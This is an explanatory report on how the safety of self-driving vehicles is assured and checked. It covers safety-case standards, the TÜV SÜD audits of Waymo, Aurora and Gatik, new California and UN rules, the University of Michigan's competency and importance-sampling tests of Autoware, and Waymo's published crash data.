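The US safety organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard specifically for autonomous products, in 2020. The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address, from sensor faults to maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, along with pitfalls to consider. It requires an independent assessment. It sets no maximum crash rate and no driving test, so the company decides what counts as safe enough and has to defend that choice.

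ISO 15026-2 is more general. It covers assurance cases, which include safety cases, for any kind of system. It requires an assurance case to have a top claim, arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions, linked in a consistent structure, but sets no requirements for the quality of their contents. The parked-van branch could therefore rely on the average response time, and an auditor could still correctly find that it conforms.

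The third set of documents comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), which Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded with SAE in 2019. One AVSC best practice covers how to assess a safety case, and another covers remote assistance. AVSC also adapted the safety management system, long established in aviation, for companies that test self-driving vehicles. Such a system consists of a safety policy with named people responsible for it, a process for finding and reducing risks, checks that the process works, and training and communication so that staff use it.

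To check whether a company follows its procedures, a reviewer can pick one hazard and trace it through the files. For "person hidden by a parked vehicle", there should be a requirement, a test for that requirement, a result for the current software version and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Tracing an incident back through the files is just as informative, because it shows whether anybody updated the safety case afterwards. Torc, a developer of self-driving trucks, wants its ordinary design and testing work to produce these records automatically, which would reduce the risk of "last-minute surprises". It would also make it harder for staff to write the records after the fact.

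Reviewers can read only a sample of the evidence, though. Suppose a company has 700 files and 35 of them are seriously flawed. An auditor who reads 20 at random has about one chance in three of seeing none of the flawed ones. An announcement that an auditor "reviewed the safety case" means little unless readers also know how many files the auditor read and who chose them.

### Strain from learned driving models

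Traditional safety engineering relies on requirements that engineers can assign to individual parts. For example, they assign the requirement "detect a pedestrian within 0.3 seconds" to the detector, test the detector and record the result. An end-to-end network may have no separate detector, so the supporting claim about response time has to rest on tests of the whole system. The results of those tests may not carry over to the street. In the 200 runs, the network might have reacted to the trolley carrying the dummy, and real pedestrians have no trolley. A reviewer can raise that defeater easily, but the company can't eliminate it by reading code. The company has to vary the trolley, the dummy and the background, and then argue that it has varied them enough.

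A company can base part of its safety case on a simpler layer that checks each planned path, like the one in Waymo's cars. If the layer rejects any path that passes within a metre of a detected person, engineers can verify that rule directly. But if the layer gets its list of people from the same network that planned the path, neither the plan nor the check will account for a pedestrian the network misses, so the safety case can't count them as independent protections.

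A company that uses a VLA model could file thousands of the model's explanations, such as "Slowing for a pedestrian emerging from behind the van", as proof that the model notices pedestrians. A reviewer should accept them only if the company has separately shown that they reflect what caused the car to brake.

VLA models also accept instructions, a problem Yu and colleagues address with templates for this kind of safety case. Their method starts from hazard analysis and risk assessment, the standard automotive procedure in which engineers list what each function does, how it could fail in each situation, and how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. Yu and colleagues add "safe events", situations in which the car should follow the instruction. Without these, a car that refused every instruction would look ideal despite being useless.

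Engineers use the analysis to fill in two templates, one for the claim that their system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Yu and colleagues did this for SimLingo, a VLA model, combining five functions with nine ordinary manoeuvres such as overtaking, turning at an intersection and reversing. To complete the templates, engineers must specify when an instruction is dangerous, which depends on the scene. An instruction to reverse is harmless in an empty car park but could be deadly if a child is behind the car. If the only camera pointed forwards, the model couldn't tell these scenes apart however much language training it had, and a reviewer should raise this problem.

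The resulting safety case applies to SimLingo running in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with a camera as its sensor and with cars and pedestrians that behave randomly. Real pedestrians don't behave randomly; they hurry for buses and follow each other across the road. The method's final step is also a weakness, because it has the engineers search the system's documents for evidence to support each claim at the bottom of the tree. An auditor would still need to look for defeaters. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous instructions, malicious instructions and explainability to future work.

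### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo, Aurora and Gatik

TÜV SÜD's 2025 audits of Waymo took several months. For the safety case audit, the firm interviewed staff and read policies on creating claims, identifying evidence, and implementing and managing the whole process. It found that the programme followed "all the guidance" in AVSC's best practice on safety case assessment and satisfied ISO 15026-2.

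In the second audit, which covered remote assistance, TÜV SÜD also examined how Waymo trains its remote staff, and found that both policies and practices followed AVSC's best practice. This is the stronger of the two findings about procedures because the auditors visited the site. An auditor who sits beside the staff can notice shortcuts that nobody would mention in an interview, although people tend to behave better when they are being watched.

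Waymo says TÜV SÜD audited its "processes for managing and assessing its safety case program", which is different from auditing the safety case itself. The finding supports the claim that the company follows sound procedures. It also indirectly supports the safety argument, since a company that manages claims carefully is less likely to use an average where it should use a worst case. Nothing in Waymo's announcement indicates that the auditors tried to refute the argument about any particular hazard, such as children near school buses, for which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. The announcement also omits how many people TÜV SÜD interviewed, which files it sampled, whether it found any shortcomings and what it was paid.

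A year earlier, TÜV SÜD had audited Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. According to the company announcement in Fleet News Daily, *Independent Audit Recognizes Aurora's High Commitment to Self-Driving Safety* (2024), the auditors reviewed Aurora's safety management system by inspecting policies and interviewing staff, including the chief executive, whom Aurora names as the person accountable for safety. They praised the company for keeping its safety team independent of its other departments and for acting on advice from an outside board. Both practices are real strengths. An independent safety engineer, for example, can delay a launch without asking the launch manager.

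That audit used as its standard AVSC's document on safety management systems, whose title limits it to "Testing and Evaluation". Aurora was preparing to run trucks without drivers. A safety management system suited to test drives with a trained person behind the wheel may need changes when the truck has no driver, so the audit's finding may not carry over to commercial service.

Gatik, whose trucks carry goods between warehouses and shops, promised far more. In October 2024, it announced an assessment covering over 700 "safety portfolios" and committed to completing and closing them all before running driverless trucks at scale. As a final step, TÜV SÜD was to confirm that the safety case conformed to UL 4600. Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024) reported that the findings would be made public, whereas Gatik said it would share "information on progress".

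Gatik (2025) announced the first result on 14 April 2025, saying that TÜV SÜD had provided "independent, third-party validation" of its approach to the safety case and to functional safety, and had found "substantial rigor and compliance". Gatik then withdrew the release. The corrected version (Gatik, 2025) calls the review "a preliminary assessment" and "a progress checkpoint", and says it was done against TÜV SÜD's own internal requirements. It describes compliance with "relevant standards" as still to come. Gatik gave no reason for the change beyond "multiple revisions".

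The Robot Report, a trade publication, had already repeated the stronger wording, that Gatik had "obtained independent safety validation". Gatik's own *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025) is subtitled a "Flawless Progress Report", although it lists six areas for assessment and reports on the company's approach to only two topics. Gatik's head of safety was more candid in Tech Brew's *Gatik shares progress as it works to launch fully driverless operations* (2025), saying "We're by no means complete".

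Gatik launched a driverless delivery service with Walmart in 2021. In mid-2025, it began the freight-only operations that the assessment was meant to precede. Gatik (2026) announced in January that it was operating at scale and said it had launched these operations after a successful independent review of "critical components" of its assessment framework. The announcement includes no results from that review and no mention of the 700 portfolios or UL 4600. Gatik may have completed the rest of the assessment privately, but it has not shown the public that it kept its 2024 promise. It reports 60,000 driverless orders "without incident", but these covered only a little more than 10,000 miles, a distance many Americans drive in a year without incident.

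| | Waymo, 2025 | Aurora, 2024 | Gatik, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Process behind the safety case; remote assistance | Safety management system | Approach to the safety case and functional safety |
| Standard | AVSC best practices; ISO 15026-2 for the safety case | AVSC document on safety management | TÜV SÜD's internal framework |
| Reported method | Policy review, interviews, site visit for remote assistance | Policy review, interviews | Review of areas such as ODD, hazard analysis and testing |
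| Announced result | Conformity | Consistent implementation | Preliminary alignment |
| Result for the safety argument itself | None announced | None announced | None announced |

All three companies described their audit as a first of some kind. The audits used different standards, so readers can't rank the companies by comparing the results.

### What regulators now require

These audits were voluntary, but California has since made a safety case compulsory, in rules approved on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), before a company can apply to deploy ordinary vehicles commercially, it has to test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage. The mileage alone proves little, because even 50,000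 miles without a crash would be compatible with a rate of one crash every 17,000 miles, which is far worse than the rate for human drivers. Most of the evidence that the vehicles are safe therefore has to come from the safety case.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January text of the rules, lists 14 elements that a safety case must include, such as validation testing, cybersecurity, fleet maintenance and incident response. Some are quite specific. For remote assistance, a company must give the average and maximum communication delay between staff and cars, and describe how it tested that the system can cope with the delay. A reviewer can use these figures to calculate stopping distances. But the element on system design covers only "non-proprietary aspects", which may leave out the driving policy.

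Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company submits a description of its safety case and the supporting evidence. It must address five areas, one of which is specifically the safety of its AI. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the complete evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". The department also acknowledges that "no single overarching safety standard exists" for automated driving, and asks companies to state which standards and methods they used.

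This sensibly limits how much a small agency has to read, but it weakens the review. A description of the parked-van branch would probably state that 200 track runs support a response time of 0.5 seconds. Only the run-by-run records would show that 0.5 seconds was an average. The department can request more information and may consult outside experts. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) predicts that it will evaluate the cases on their substance. How much the rules achieve will depend on whether the department's reviewers know which records to request.

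The written requirements in the UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 go further. The audited safety management system must cover the whole life of the ADS, and the car must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that the safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, and that simulations, track tests and road tests must all be credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules took about ten years to write.

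Credibility matters most for simulation, where a company can run a million versions of the parked-van scene overnight. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, every result is wrong in the same direction. A June amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's purpose and limits. A reviewer could then check whether the company had exceeded those limits, for instance by using a model it had validated only on dry roads to simulate wet braking.

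Much of the detail is in a draft guidance document, which explains the rules without adding obligations. Summaries on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that the guidance leaves much to judgement. Companies can demonstrate that they have tested enough kinds of situation by referring to the environment, the skills the car needs, the type of scenario and the rules of the road, though according to a footnote none of these is sufficient alone. A revision removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size in tests of what the car does when it has to hand over or stop. Testing laboratories need no accreditation.

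The assessors can run their own tests to confirm the company's results, and the guidance suggests using the claims in the safety case to help choose scenarios. This works well for catching false claims but less well for catching omissions, because a hazard the company never thought of will be missing from its safety case and could then be missing from the tests. The guidance does at least allow tests at and beyond the edge of the ODD.

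Even the required level of safety is open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 that would have each manufacturer explain how it determines what a "competent and careful human driver" would achieve. One company might model a reference driver's reaction time, while another might list the behaviour expected of good drivers. If the reference driver takes one second to react to the pedestrian, the car with a response time of 0.7 seconds exceeds the standard even though it hits her.

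In the European Union, makers of fully automated vehicles already faced similar duties under a 2022 regulation written for small production runs. It provides for an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, an assessment of the safety concept, and physical tests. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the goal that self-driving vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The UN text would not bind anyone in the United States unless NHTSA turned it into a federal rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the American representative intended to publish the draft for public comment.

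### Who pays, who picks the standard and who publishes

An audit's independence depends on the terms on which the auditor is hired. Waymo, Aurora and Gatik were TÜV SÜD's clients, and a firm that disappoints a client may not be hired again. Waymo had hired TÜV SÜD to evaluate its programme for first responders before hiring it for the two audits of 2025. The same TÜV SÜD director, Bijoy Bhaskaran, supplied warm quotations for Aurora's and Waymo's announcements. None of this shows that the findings were wrong, but it illustrates why Brundage and colleagues reserve their higher levels of assurance for auditors paid by someone other than the audited company.

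TÜV SÜD has a financial reason to protect its reputation. It has issued hundreds of thousands of certificates across many industries, and a scandal over one of them could cost it more than any single client is worth. This encourages careful auditing when mistakes are easy to detect, such as when a certified boiler explodes. The incentive is weaker for a process audit, because after a crash the auditor can truthfully say that it checked the company's procedures and did not certify the car's driving.

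Tech Brew named both TÜV SÜD and Edge Case Research, a risk management firm, as conducting Gatik's assessment. According to Gatik's October 2024 release, however, Edge Case was supporting development, testing and safety engineering, and Gatik started its safety case from Edge Case's template. This help probably makes the safety case better, but it means Edge Case can't judge the result independently.

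The choice of standard also matters. An industry consortium wrote the AVSC practices, and TÜV SÜD wrote the framework that it applied to Gatik. Critics can fairly object that companies are setting the requirements they are judged by. Companies have an interest in requirements that they already meet, and a practice that every member of a consortium must accept is unlikely to be one that any member fails. Government rules don't entirely avoid this problem, since California's DMV says that its 14 elements "reflect industry best practices".

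The reply is that most of the people who understand these systems work in the industry, and that a shared written standard gives auditors something definite to check, whoever wrote it. A company that promises only to "put safety first" can't fail an audit, because the promise is too vague to test. If a standard requires the company to record its reason for accepting each risk, an auditor can look for missing reasons in the register, and a second auditor with the same files should find the same gaps. A shared standard also prevents the company from quietly weakening the requirements between one year's audit and the next.

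This reply is right, but limited. It works best for definite requirements, such as keeping a register, and poorly for phrases like "adequate training", on which two honest auditors could disagree. It doesn't show that the standard is strict enough. It also requires that outsiders can see both the standard and the detailed findings, so it doesn't apply to an auditor's internal framework, and the conclusions about Waymo and Aurora are hard to test.

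The weakest part of the present arrangements is publication. The three companies announced their own results, all of them favourable. A company that did badly could say nothing, so the public cannot know how many audits ended in failure or were abandoned. Gatik's correction is a rare example of a client's description differing from the auditor's finding, and outsiders could see the difference only because the company issued two versions.

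Under the UN rules, a public authority or a body acting for it will carry out the assessment in countries that approve vehicles before sale, so the manufacturer will no longer choose the standard. The manufacturer may still pay for the assessment, because manufacturers in Europe commonly choose and pay the technical services, such as TÜV SÜD, that test their vehicles. California's DMV can pick its own experts, who then work for the DMV rather than the company.

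Voluntary audits could improve more quickly. A company could announce an audit before it starts, name the standard and the auditor, and agree in the contract that the auditor will publish the scope, the sample size and every failure to meet the standard, whatever the outcome. The public could learn a good deal about the company's procedures from an entry such as "3 of 40 hazard files lacked a test result for the current software", which would reveal nothing to competitors about how its cars drive.

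## Testing the driving from outside

Good procedures don't guarantee good driving, so someone also has to test how the car behaves in traffic. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a two-part method for doing this. A competency test checks individual skills, such as stopping for a pedestrian, much like a driving test for people. A traffic test then has the car drive laps of a simulated town to estimate how often it crashes. They tried both on Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS widely used in research because anyone can download it. Autoware doesn't represent commercial fleets, and the team says it may not drive as well as Waymo's cars, but its results are still useful for seeing what this kind of test can find and what it misses.

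### The competency test

The team chose 14 skills for an ODD of city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and without rain. It then turned each skill into a scenario described by a few numbers. In the cut-in scenario, another car changes lanes in front of the tested car. Once it starts to move sideways, it keeps a constant speed and does not react to the tested car, so the gap between the cars at that moment and the difference in their speeds are enough to define a case. For a pedestrian who steps into the road, the numbers are her distance from the car and her walking speed.

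Some combinations hardly ever happen on real roads, so the team fitted the cut-in scenario to 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded traffic. It then graded the cases by how hard the tested car would have to brake. A car that closes on a slower one at speed v, with a gap d between them, has to brake at v²/2d if it reacts at once. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the grades work out like this:

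| Gap | Braking needed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.8 m/s² | Low risk |
| 6 m | 3.0 m/s² | Medium risk |
| 4 m | 4.5 m/s² | High risk |
| 2 m | 9.0 m/s² | Infeasible |

The boundaries between the grades are based on recorded human driving. A high-risk cut-in requires harder braking than drivers used in 99% of recorded cut-ins, up to a limit of about 7 metres per second squared, which is roughly what tyres can manage on a dry road. The team leaves out infeasible cases, which no car could pass, and trivial ones, which nearly every car would pass. It picks more cases from the difficult regions than from the easy ones.

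The full test has 783 cases. The car drives each one three times because the software and the test equipment both vary from run to run. The car fails a case if it has a collision in any run, and it fails a skill if it fails any case testing that skill.

Autoware passed six of the 14 skills, as Liu and colleagues report. It coped with cars cutting in, cars drifting over from the next lane, a car ahead that sped up and braked, a stopped car partly blocking the lane, pedestrians at a crosswalk, and traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

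| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78 of 99 (79%) |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 109 of 153 (71%) |
| Another car turns left across its path | 99 | 165 of 297 (56%) |
| Another car merges into the roundabout | 74 | 102 of 222 (46%) |
| Autoware turns right | 37 | 36 of 111 (32%) |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 | 8 of 120 (7%) |
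| Another car turns right in front of it | 72 | 6 of 216 (3%) |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 91 | 7 of 273 (3%) |

Some of the worst failures happened in low-risk runs. Of the 27 low-risk runs with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, 21 ended in a collision, although the car was travelling at only 18 km/h. It usually braked late and too gently.

A pass means only that the car touched nothing. Autoware passed the skill with the stopped car even though it once came within 24 centimetres of it. At crosswalks it was too cautious, often waiting more than five seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, which could provoke the driver behind into doing something rash. The Michigan team therefore also sorts each collision-free run into one of five bands, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. A published result should include these bands, since a pass alone doesn't show whether the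 car drove too aggressively or too cautiously.

### What a pass is worth

Autoware had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases. If a car fails a share p of such cases, its chance of passing 36 independent ones is (1 − p)³⁶, which is about 5% when p is 0.08. The 36 collision-free cases therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 8%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 collision-free cases, and ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

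Counting all 108 runs instead of the 36 cases would wrongly lower the limit to 2.7%, because the three runs of each case are nearly identical. When another car turned left across Autoware's path, the 165 collisions came from 55 cases, each of which had a collision in all three runs, and the other 44 cases had none. The repeats added almost no information about how Autoware handles left-turning cars in general, but they are still worth doing because they can catch software that behaves inconsistently in the same situation.

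The calculation is also valid only if the tester drew the cases at random from the situations that matter. The Michigan team deliberately over-represented difficult cases, so 8% isn't an estimate for everyday cut-ins, most of which are easier. But even a random sample can miss failures if they cluster in a small part of the possible cases. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives an example with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. A calculation had marked a region of starting positions as safe, but about 0.8% of them led to a collision, and these lay near the region's edge. A random sample of 36 starting positions would miss all of these about three times in four.

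Liu and colleagues address this problem by assuming that a car that passes one case will probably also pass similar ones. Each passed case then counts as evidence about a range of similar cases, and the range is narrower when the case is harder. The team adds cases until these ranges give 95% "confidence" in the skill. This 95% is the share of covered situations in which the car should avoid a collision if the team's assumptions about similar cases are right. It has a different meaning from the 95% in the calculation above.

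The assumption is reasonable for a car whose braking changes smoothly with distance, but some of Autoware's results are hard to reconcile with it. In one case, another car turned right in front of it with about 1.25 seconds to impact. In one of three runs, Autoware never braked and hit the car. In the other two, it had only a few hundredths of a second more, and it braked and avoided a collision. Since such small changes can flip the result, a tester should add extra cases with conditions close to those of any near miss.

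A set of tests without a collision can be weak evidence of safety, as an earlier version of the study shows. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that Autoware had turned left across traffic in 53 cases without a collision, and they gave it a pass. In the 2026 version, they used 91 cases, five of which produced collisions, and changed the verdict to a fail. Five out of 91 is 5.5%, almost exactly the highest failure rate consistent with 53 collision-free cases, so Autoware may not have got any worse at turning left.

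Three other verdicts changed. Joining a roundabout went from pass to fail, while cut-ins and cars drifting over from the next lane went from fail to pass. The total stayed at six out of 14. The 2026 papers do not explain these changes. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that nothing had changed, so testers should publish results for each case, along with the software version and any changes to the test.

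### Making rare dangers common

The competency test covers only situations that somebody thought of. For the traffic test, the team built a simulation of Mcity, the university's test town, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Other cars drive around it realistically, and occasionally one of their drivers makes a mistake.

The difficulty is that people rarely crash. At Michigan's rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles, a tester would have to simulate over three million miles to see ten of them. The team gets around this with importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent and then gives each one less weight in the result:

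P(A) ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) · P(A | xᵢ), where W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

A is a crash, n is the number of simulated trips and xᵢ is what the other road users do on trip i. P(A | xᵢ) is the chance that the car crashes on that trip, which the tester can record as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of behaviour x in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the altered traffic.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind the parked van on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits her one time in ten. The true crash rate is one per 100,000 trips, so 1,000 trips in natural traffic would almost certainly produce no crash. The tester makes her step out on half of all trips instead. Over 1,000 trips, she steps out about 500 times and the car hits her about 50 times. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because the tester made the event 5,000 times as common. The estimate is 50 ×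 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash per 100,000 trips, which matches the true rate.

This works because the tester weights each event by P/q, where P is its probability in natural traffic and q is its probability in the altered traffic, so on average it counts for P. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but only if every event that could lead to a crash can still happen in the altered traffic.

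A tester who picks the wrong events to amplify can still get a useless answer. Suppose the van's driver also opens his door into the car's path on one trip in 50,000, and the car always hits it. The true crash rate is now three per 100,000 trips. If the door opens on only one trip in five million in the altered traffic, a test of 1,000 trips will nearly always miss this event and give an estimate a third of the true rate. In the rare test that includes it, that crash has a weight of 100 and pushes the estimate up to one crash in ten trips. The average over thousands of tests is still right, but nobody runs that many. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) warns that a poor choice of sampling distribution can make the estimate more erratic than plain sampling would.

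The traffic test builds on earlier work by Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. At each moment, their software takes every move a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies its natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash. Because the tested car is a black box, the software estimates that chance using a simple model of a driver as a stand-in. It then alters the behaviour of only the most dangerous vehicle. This keeps the weights manageable, because a trip's weight is the product of the ratios P/q for all the altered moves, and multiplying many such ratios can make it very unstable.

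Feng and colleagues also guard against a stand-in model that overlooks a danger. With probability ε, the chosen vehicle does what it would naturally have done. If ε is 0.5, every move remains at least half as likely as in real traffic, so a single altered move can multiply the weight by at most two. This would have prevented the weight of 100 in the van door example.

The formula in the new Michigan papers omits this safeguard and sets ε to 3,000, so the probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of one. The software must therefore use a different rule. The May 2025 version describes a workable one, which multiplies the chance of each predicted collision by 3,000 but caps it at 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. An auditor who wanted to rely on the crash rate should check which rule the software followed, which is possible because the simulator, TeraSim, is open source.

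### The crash rate

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing. Liu and colleagues estimate that it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times as often as human drivers in Michigan. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the simulator records even contact at walking pace, while state crash records miss many minor collisions. But even if Michigan's records missed nine crashes out of ten, Autoware would crash about a hundred times as often as human drivers.

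Autoware is not a demanding test of importance sampling, because with a crash every 330 miles, plain simulation would also have found plenty of crashes. Importance sampling becomes necessary when the tested car is about as safe as a human driver. Feng and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested two simulated drivers on a motorway, one about as safe as human drivers and one safer. Importance sampling gave the same crash rates as plain simulation with about 500 times fewer trips for one driver and 6,000 times fewer for the other. But both were simple driving models, and the one about as safe as humans used the same kind of rules as the stand-in.

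*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two related search methods to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck and found rare failures where plain random testing had found none. This suggests that a clean record in random simulation is weak evidence that good commercial software has no rare failures.

The traffic test also found faults that nobody had thought to look for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware planned a way around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in certain positions, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. The developers fixed the bug after the team reported it. According to the May 2025 version, however, the crash rate excludes laps on which the car got stuck. A car stuck in a roundabout is a hazard to everyone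 behind it, so the number of excluded laps belongs next to the crash rate.

### Simulated people and sensors

A simulator's crash rates are reliable only if its traffic is realistic. The team gave each simulated human driver a small chance of failing to notice a neighbouring car for a while, compared the resulting crashes with real statistics, then changed the chances and reran the simulation until the two agreed. With only these drivers in Mcity, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. The team takes this match as confirmation that the simulation is realistic, but it had adjusted the drivers to produce it. Correctly predicting something the team had not adjusted for, such as the crash rate in another town or the number of near misses, would be stronger evidence.

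Simulated drivers can also crash at a realistic rate but for unrealistic reasons. The team cites research that attributes about 41% of crashes to drivers who failed to notice something and 33% to bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap. Its simulated drivers make only the first kind of mistake. A car that handles inattentive drivers well might cope badly with reckless ones, and the simulated crash rate would not show it. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make dangerous behaviour more realistic by looking up records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated road users. This should help with the kinds of crash that people already have, but it is less clear that it would help with new kinds, such as those caused by people who try to bully a robotaxi into giving way.

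In the competency test, the other road users don't react. This is usually a sensible way to make a test repeatable, but it can produce odd failures. In two of the roundabout cases, Autoware went first and then braked almost to a stop, and the other car drove into the back of it at about 7 km/h. Most real drivers would have stopped. Autoware's braking was still poor, but a tester should report such collisions separately from those in which Autoware drove into somebody.

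The biggest simplification was that the team skipped Autoware's perception software and told the planner exactly where every car and pedestrian was. The "detect and respond" skill for pedestrians at crosswalks therefore tested only the response. This is a fair way to test decisions, but the results don't show whether Autoware would detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, and its crash rate with real sensors could be higher than 3.01 per 1,000 miles.

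An end-to-end network can't skip this step, because its only input is the sensor data. The tester has to generate artificial camera images, and the network may respond to flaws in them that a person would never notice. To check for this, the tester can stage the same few scenes on a track and in the simulator, then compare when the car starts to brake and how hard. The team drove a real Lincoln with Autoware around Mcity and saw a similar variety of crashes. But the other cars existed only in software, and the planner again received their exact positions, so the drive mainly checked how the vehicle itself moves.

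### Situations outside the test

The 14 skills correspond to crash types that made up 63.3% of crashes reported in the county around Mcity in 2021. That percentage is a weak measure of coverage because the types are very broad. "Rear-end" includes both a driver who follows too closely in traffic and one who hits a stationary fire engine around a bend, and a car could handle one of these situations but not the other.

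The skills leave out a lot of what the ODD contains. In the scenarios with pedestrians, the person is visible from the start, so none of them tests the street with the parked van. The scenarios also leave out school buses and construction zones, and Waymo has had trouble with both. The team chose an ODD that excludes rain and darkness, so a company that operates at night would need a different test. The team calls its list a demonstration that others can extend. It also makes a good case for starting with ordinary driving, citing a study in which over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

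A fixed list also lets a company tune its software to the known cases. The traffic test is harder to prepare for because the other cars behave differently on every lap. But the route stays the same and the simulator is public, so a company could train its software in Mcity for as long as it likes. Such practice is fine if it improves the car's driving in general. To check whether it does, a tester can keep some cases and a second town secret, then compare the car's results there with its results on the published ones. If a car passes 99% of the published cases but only 85% of equally difficult secret ones, its software is tuned to the published cases.

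### Cars that outsiders cannot buy

The Michigan team also tested a car sold to the public, a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. At the Mcity track, the team checked how the Tesla responded to a car turning left across its path and to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. A dummy car and a dummy child rode on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. The team needed no data from Tesla and attached only a satellite positioning receiver to the car, so that the platforms could start moving at the right moment.

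The car passed all ten cases, five for each skill. Five passes can't establish that the car drives well, because they leave open a failure rate of up to 45%. The team says it only wanted to show that such a test is feasible. But even a test this small can rule out terrible driving, because software that failed as often as Autoware did with pedestrians in simulation would pass five cases by luck less than once in a thousand attempts.

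Nobody can run the same tests on a Waymo robotaxi without Waymo's help, because the company doesn't sell its cars. A researcher can book a ride, but throwing a child dummy in front of the car on a public street would endanger people nearby. If Waymo lends a car, it chooses the car and software, and can ask for a say in what the researcher publishes. A regulator could solve this by making testing a condition of the permit, and letting the tester pick a car from the fleet on the day and record its software version. Without such a rule, the public can get independent test results for free software and for cars on sale, but not for driverless fleets already in service. For those fleets, outsiders have to rely mostly on crash rates.

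### Good driving and the reasons for it

Even a perfect result does not reveal why the car did the right thing. Autoware stopped for pedestrians at a crosswalk in all 150 runs, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs without a crosswalk. Its yielding therefore depended on the crosswalk as well as the person, which the crosswalk runs alone could not have shown.

A table of results would list some runs as collisions Autoware avoided, even though it did not avoid them by responding to the danger. In 44 runs, an oncoming car drifted into Autoware's lane without a collision, but Autoware did not steer out of the way in any of them. In 20 the other car just missed it, and in 24 the test ended before the two met. In 15 of the 21 collision-free runs with pedestrians away from a crosswalk, Autoware had driven past before the person reached its path. In three of those 15, it started to brake only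 after passing the place where the person was crossing.

Removing the pedestrian or the crosswalk markings, one at a time, would show which of them affects the braking. It wouldn't show how the software uses them, because two different programs can brake in the same tests. One might recognise a person and predict that she will keep walking, while the other slows for any upright shape near white stripes. They would behave differently only in a scene the tester hasn't tried, such as one with a pedestrian who has fallen over.

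While turning left on a green light, Autoware slowed down and stopped in the middle of the junction. Its prediction software had ignored the traffic lights and predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through a red one. Someone watching from the pavement might have put the stop down to caution or a faulty sensor, but the Michigan team could identify the cause because Autoware has a separate module for predictions and its public manual lists this limitation.

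## Checking the crash figures a company publishes

Outsiders can't test Waymo's driverless cars without its help, but they can check much of its crash record. The company runs an outcome dashboard, the Safety Impact Hub, covering the 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. On it, Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The hub gives the difference and the percentage for each outcome, and these imply the following counts:

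| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sets out the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo's own researchers did this work, which is a good reason to check the figures, and Waymo publishes the data needed to do so.

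### Matching crashes to federal reports

Waymo publishes four data files. One gives its miles in each city, another lists its crashes, a third contains the rates and comparisons, and the fourth breaks down Waymo's miles and human drivers' crashes by map cell, each about half a square mile.

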